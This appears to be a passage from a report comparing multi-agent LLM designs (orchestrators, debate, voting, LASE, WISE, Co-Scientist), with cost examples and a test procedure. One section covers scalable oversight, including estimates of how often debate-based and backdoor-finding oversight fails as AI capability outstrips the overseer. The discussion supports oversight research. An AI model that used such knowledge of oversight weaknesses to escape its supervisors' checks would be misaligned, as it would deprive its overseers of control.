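Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance. For human judges, a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy, and discussion after reading the debate didn't improve accuracy.

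### From hidden texts to stronger reasoners

Hiding a text from the judge only imperfectly simulates a more capable debater. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas future systems may also reason and persuade better than the people supervising them.

A debater can quote the note about the subsidiary from the company's accounts, and an investor who hasn't read the report can look it up. This is similar to the QuALITY experiments, so their results are encouraging for this kind of dispute. But a dispute over whether the sale price was fair may depend on a valuation the investor can't follow, in which case quotations won't settle it.

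The studies without a hidden text are more relevant to that problem, but their results are weaker. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little benefit over unaided judges. The newer experiments by Elasky and colleagues found large gains over consultancy, but only when the judge could check the critic's objections. Their judges were also far behind the debaters in only some respects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the puzzles alone, compared with 60.5% for Opus 4.6, but it could still test a proposed rule against the examples. If the gap became so wide that the judge couldn't test an objection, one of the two conditions for success would no longer be met.

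Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game and gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess. In an ordinary Elo game, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times out of eleven. They also considered oversight in steps, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next.

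With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about identifying hidden enemies), 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fell further for stronger systems. Success means something different in each game, so these figures don't show that debate would catch a backdoor more often than a direct search would.

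All of this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production as of October 2026.

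## Choosing between the two designs and combining them

An orchestrator helps when a task involves more work than one agent can do well, and debate can help when some agents have the right answer and others don't. Many tasks meet neither condition, so it makes sense to start with the options that use less compute, testing them on a few hundred questions with known answers.

### Six steps, cheapest first

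1. Measure one agent. Give it the same tools and token budget that a team would get, and stop here if it is accurate enough. The evidence for starting this way is strong. A single agent usually did at least as well as a team with an equal budget, and the 45% threshold of Kim and colleagues predicted losses from extra agents better than gains.
2. Ask whether the task splits into independent parts. If it does, and there is more material than one agent can read carefully, the evidence moderately favours an orchestrator. For long chains of steps, or for parts that have to fit together closely, it favours one agent.
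3. Ask whether a program can check the result by running it. Software has tests, and a formal proof has a proof checker. An agent can then fix whatever fails before anyone pays for a discussion. The argument for this step is strong, because a test doesn't share the model's blind spots, but few experiments compare testing with debate directly.
4. Sample several answers and take a vote. There is strong evidence that a vote beats a single answer on questions with short answers, and fairly strong evidence that it matches or beats a debate of the same cost.
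5. Look at the disagreement. Compare the accuracy of unanimous and split votes, and count how often an outvoted agent was right. Debates rarely produce a right answer that no agent had at the start, so this count roughly limits what a debate can add.
6. Debate only the disputed questions, and only if the agents can check one another's arguments. The evidence for this step is weak. The reported gains are small and come from older models.

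Under step 2, an orchestrator suits the company's accounts, because the notes, filings and transcripts are long and separate. Whether the director's relative paid a fair price may be better suited to debate, because the evidence fits on a few pages, no program can settle the question, and agents may well disagree. The orchestrator could assign the reading first, then put that one question to several agents and let them debate if their answers differ.

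### Which tasks gain from splitting

Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) studied step 2 in *MAS-Orchestra* by writing artificial word problems whose structure they could control. Some had a long chain of steps, some had one step that needed many earlier results, and some consisted of several unrelated problems. The researchers compared a single agent with a team whose orchestrator they had trained on problems of the same kind.

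When the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the team won on every structure except the long chains. Its advantage disappeared on every structure with the stronger gpt-oss-120B. Ke and colleagues conclude that teams help most when a task is near the limit of what each agent can do. A team that is worth building for one model may therefore not be worth building for a stronger one.

The exception was a test with planted errors. Each part of the problem came with a note containing a wrong result for an earlier part and an instruction to verify it. The single agent often accepted the wrong result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero, while the team did much better. In one example, the orchestrator added a final agent with instructions that guarded against the false notes. But the orchestrator had practised on 3,000 problems of this type and the single agent on none. The orchestrator may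 have learned from this practice that the notes were false, and a developer could give a single agent the same information in one sentence.

### Debating only the disputed questions

A system can detect uncertainty by measuring one agent's confidence or by checking whether several agents agree.

Yoa and colleagues' method, LASE, uses one agent's confidence to decide when to involve others. That agent, the leader, first answers alone. If every token in its final answer had a high probability and few plausible alternatives, the system returns that answer. Otherwise a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still too low, another agent offers support, and an expert agent can follow. The process stops as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough. Only the leader reads the other agents' messages.

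The table compares LASE with a vote over seven answers and a two-round debate among three agents. The numbers in brackets are average tokens per question.

| Test and model | One answer | Vote | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Competition maths, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
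| Hardest problems only, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| Hardest problems only, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

LASE was slightly more accurate than the vote in all four rows and used about a fifth to a quarter as many tokens. The scoring may have missed some right answers, though, because GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on a set that also includes easier ones.

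Yoa and colleagues also ran LASE five times per question and took a vote on the results. With Gemini on the first test, this scored 88.0% using 5,400 tokens, while the ordinary vote scored 86.4% using 5,200. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, and LASE with voting leads by eight questions out of 500.

Most of the saving comes from stopping early, which doesn't require debate. A system could also take one answer and, only when its confidence is low, sample more and take a vote. Yoa and colleagues didn't test this, so their results are clearer evidence for using less compute on easy questions than for debating hard ones. LASE also needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't make available.

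Disagreement between agents can be used with any model as a sign that an answer is unreliable. In *L-MAD*, agents decided whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code supported a statement. For mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. When the agents split, as they did on about a quarter of the questions, the majority was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing because half the statements were true.

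The paper recommends sending split cases to human experts and automating unanimous ones, but three in ten unanimous answers are wrong, which is too many for legal work. The agents also voted after a discussion, so their agreement is less informative than agreement among independent answers.

Two of the legal cases show why disagreement is a sensible trigger for debate. In one, a single agent overlooked an exception at the end of an article in all three attempts. A debater pointed to the exception, and the others could check it against the text. In the other, all three agents began with the right answer, then abandoned it in the second round because of a spurious objection. If the agents had debated only when their first votes were split, they would have kept the right answer.

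*L-MAD* also reports that debate beat a vote by 6 to 8 points with two of its four models, using the better of two ways to end the debate. However, the vote had only three samples, generated with so little randomness that they were probably almost identical. Debate scored below the vote with the strongest and weakest models.

### The cost for 1,000 questions

Suppose five agents answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each answer uses one unit of compute. A vote then takes 5 units per question, and two debate rounds take 10 more. These totals leave out the compute used for reading. The example takes its accuracy figures from *L-MAD* and assumes that the agents voted before any discussion.

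| Vote | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 750 | 525 | 225 |
| Split | 250 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 645 | 355 |

- Voting on everything costs 5,000 units.
- Debating everything costs 15,000.
- Debating only the split cases costs 5,000 + 250 × 10 = 7,500.

The selective debate uses half as many units as the full one, but it can change only a quarter of the answers. Raising overall accuracy by one point takes 10 more right answers, which is a four-point rise on the 250 split cases. To move the system from 64.5% to 67.5%, the debates would have to raise accuracy on those cases from 48% to 60%. Each of the 30 extra right answers would take about 83 units.

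On a yes-or-no question, the minority is right whenever the majority is wrong, so a perfect debate could correct all 130 errors in the split cases and raise overall accuracy to 77.5%. The other 225 errors are unanimous, so selective debate leaves them uncorrected. Debating the unanimous questions as well would use another 7,500 units and could change some of the 525 right answers to wrong ones. If that happened to 2% of them and the debates corrected none of the unanimous errors, overall accuracy would fall by about one percentage point.

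The 250 split cases could instead go to people, who would bring overall accuracy to 75% if they answered 90% of them correctly. Another option is to collect ten more independent answers per question, which would use the same 2,500 units as the debates. If each answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right, going from five votes to fifteen raises the majority's accuracy from 68% to 79%. If the chance is 40%, the majority's accuracy falls from 32% to 21%. More votes strengthen whichever answer the model already favours, while in a debate a good argument for the other answer could change the result. Whether debate does better in practice depends on the questions, so a team has to measure it.

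### A debate as one of the orchestrator's tools

Ke and colleagues also built a system in which debate is one of the subagents an orchestrator can call. The orchestrator sends the debate a question and receives an answer, without managing the exchange. The other subagents give a single step-by-step answer, take a vote, revise their own work or search for documents.

The orchestrator writes its whole plan at once, choosing the subagents and how results pass between them. A program carries out the plan, and the orchestrator receives no results until the program finishes. In training, the orchestrator writes several plans for the same question. Each plan scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training favours the plans that scored higher than the others.

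The orchestrator was the small Qwen2.5-7B and the subagents ran on gpt-oss-120B. The scores below are averages over eight attempts.

| Test | Vote | Debate | Search agent | Trained orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 57.5% | 62.1% | – | 66.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 51.7% | 57.5% | – | 61.3% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 62.9% | 64.1% | – | 65.2% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 35.5% | 36.9% | 46.4% | 49.0% |
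| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 11.0% |

On the maths and science tests, Ke and colleagues allowed only one subagent per question. The orchestrator learned to hand over the whole question, mostly to the debate or to the agent that revises its own work. It scored about four percentage points higher on each of the two maths tests than a system that always called the debate. Each test has only 30 questions, and the gains amount to 10 and 9 more correct answers in 240 attempts per test.

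On the last two tests, debaters without a search tool could not find the missing facts. The orchestrator learned to run several searches in parallel, usually three or four, and combine the results. This is ordinary orchestration, and it scored about 2.5 points higher than a single search agent. So the system used debate for single hard questions and subagents for gathering evidence, much as the six steps suggest.

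The training seems to matter a lot. When GPT-5 acted as the orchestrator without it, the system scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, below the score for always calling the debate. Models trained to reason at length also made worse orchestrators. They tended to solve the problem themselves and then pass it to one simple subagent, even if the subagent was better at solving it. A developer who adds a debate tool to an agent should therefore check when the agent calls it. This system was one of the six that mostly lost to a plain vote in tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues.

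### An orchestrator that questions the debaters

An orchestrator can also run a debate. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) does this for puzzles that combine text and pictures. Solver agents propose answers, and reflector agents mark each solution as wrong, uncertain or right and explain the mark. The orchestrator turns the criticism into questions that direct each solver back to a part of the picture or the text. Each solver then revises its answer from only these questions and its own earlier work. It doesn't see the other solvers' answers, which should make it harder to copy the majority.

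A statistical method, rather than a simple vote, determines the final answer. It compares the agents' answers and marks across all the puzzles, estimates how often each agent makes each kind of mistake, and gives unreliable agents less weight. It needs a batch of questions but no answer key. In one puzzle about the heights of fire-escape ladders, no solver gave the right answer, 20, in the first round. That answer appeared in later rounds, but the reflectors still gave 16 better marks. After reweighting the agents, the method selected 20.

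The main test was 840 puzzles from children's maths competitions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over answers from GPT-4.1 | 63.2% |
| RECONCILE, an earlier debate method, with three different models | 62.0% |
| WISE with the same three models and a plain majority vote | 63.9% |
| WISE with the same three models and its own weighting | 68.1% |

With a plain majority vote at the end, the debate with reflectors and challenge questions beat GPT-4.1's own vote by less than a point. The rest of the lead came from the weighting. A future test could apply the same weighting to independent answers, which would show whether the debate was necessary. The methods also used different numbers of model calls. Three solvers and three reflectors can need 15 calls per round, though strong models usually finished in one or two rounds.

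Combining two different models raised scores more than having one model play both solver and reflector. On a harder set of puzzles, GPT-4.1 scored 17.7% alone and 18.2% in both roles, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 18.1% alone and 17.5% in both roles. Together, the two models scored 26.9%. These scores are low, since guessing would get 20% if the puzzles kept the five options of the originals, but the pattern is consistent with other evidence that copies of one model do little to improve each other's answers.

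Reviewers don't need all the information. GPT-4o's score on the main test rose from 47.7% to 51.5% when two models that couldn't see the pictures replaced it as the reflector. Those models could still check whether GPT-4o's reasoning made sense.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Voting is useless when every answer is different. If a biologist asks why a drug stops working, fifty agents may return fifty different hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that combines both designs for this kind of task.

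A supervisor agent breaks the research goal into steps and runs specialized agents in parallel. One proposes hypotheses, another reviews them for correctness and novelty, and a third groups similar ones. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and gives them Elo ratings. Another agent combines and improves the leading hypotheses, which go back into the tournament. The last agent collects the lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

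In a standard Elo system, the winner of a comparison gains

*K* × (1 − *E*), where *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

Here *R*₁ is the winner's rating, *R*₂ is the loser's, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. With *K* at 32, a hypothesis that beats one with the same rating gains 16 points. It gains about 29 if its rival was rated 400 points higher, and about 3 if its rival was rated 400 points lower. Ratings save work because the system doesn't have to compare every pair of hypotheses, and 50 hypotheses would make 1,225 pairs.

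Scientists already use the system. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that individual researchers would get access through a tool called Hypothesis Generation. Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories were among the organizations trying a business version. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes the tool as linking claims to their sources so that researchers can check them. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, a newsletter issue on AI in science, reports that Google has since extended the system to complete research cycles that include operating laboratory equipment.

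The ranking is the weak point. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that debate scores and Elo tournaments amount to one model grading another. A hypothesis can win because the ranking agent is biased toward hypotheses of that kind. In the experiment by Havranek and Irsova, an AI judge gave first place to a report that the papers' own authors liked less. Laboratory tests have supported some of the hypotheses from Google's system, which is much better evidence than a high rating. But Google DeepMind's account doesn't compare the tournament with a simpler way of ranking, so it can't show how much the debates contribute. Most of the system's computation goes into checking hypotheses against scientific literature and data, which is closer to step 3 than to step 6.

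*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) places an experiment between two debates. In the first, three agents discuss possible hypotheses: one proposes bold ideas, one judges their feasibility, and one looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent condenses the discussion into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. After the experiment, three other agents discuss the results, including whether the findings could be due to chance or leaked data. This second group has new evidence to discuss, which debaters in most studies lack.

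### A test against an equal-budget vote

Whatever design a team chooses, it should have to beat a vote that costs the same.

1. Collect at least 300 questions with known answers from the system's real work. Use half of them to choose the prompts, the number of rounds and the rule for starting a debate. Keep the other half for the final comparison.
2. Run the chosen design and record its full cost, including the text that agents read.
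3. Spend the same amount on independent answers and take a vote. The agents should have the same tools. If the design debates only disputed questions, spend the extra answers on those questions too.
4. Count the questions that only one of the two methods got right.
5. Look at what the discussion changed, especially right answers that became wrong.

For example, suppose the debate alone is right on 18 of the 150 final questions, the vote alone is right on 10, and they agree on the rest. The debate is ahead by eight questions, or about five percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. The team should test more questions before paying for the debate permanently.

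When the output is a report, the fair baseline is a set of independent drafts from which one agent chooses the best. People who know the subject should compare the results without knowing which design produced them.

The team should repeat the test whenever it changes models, starting again with one agent.
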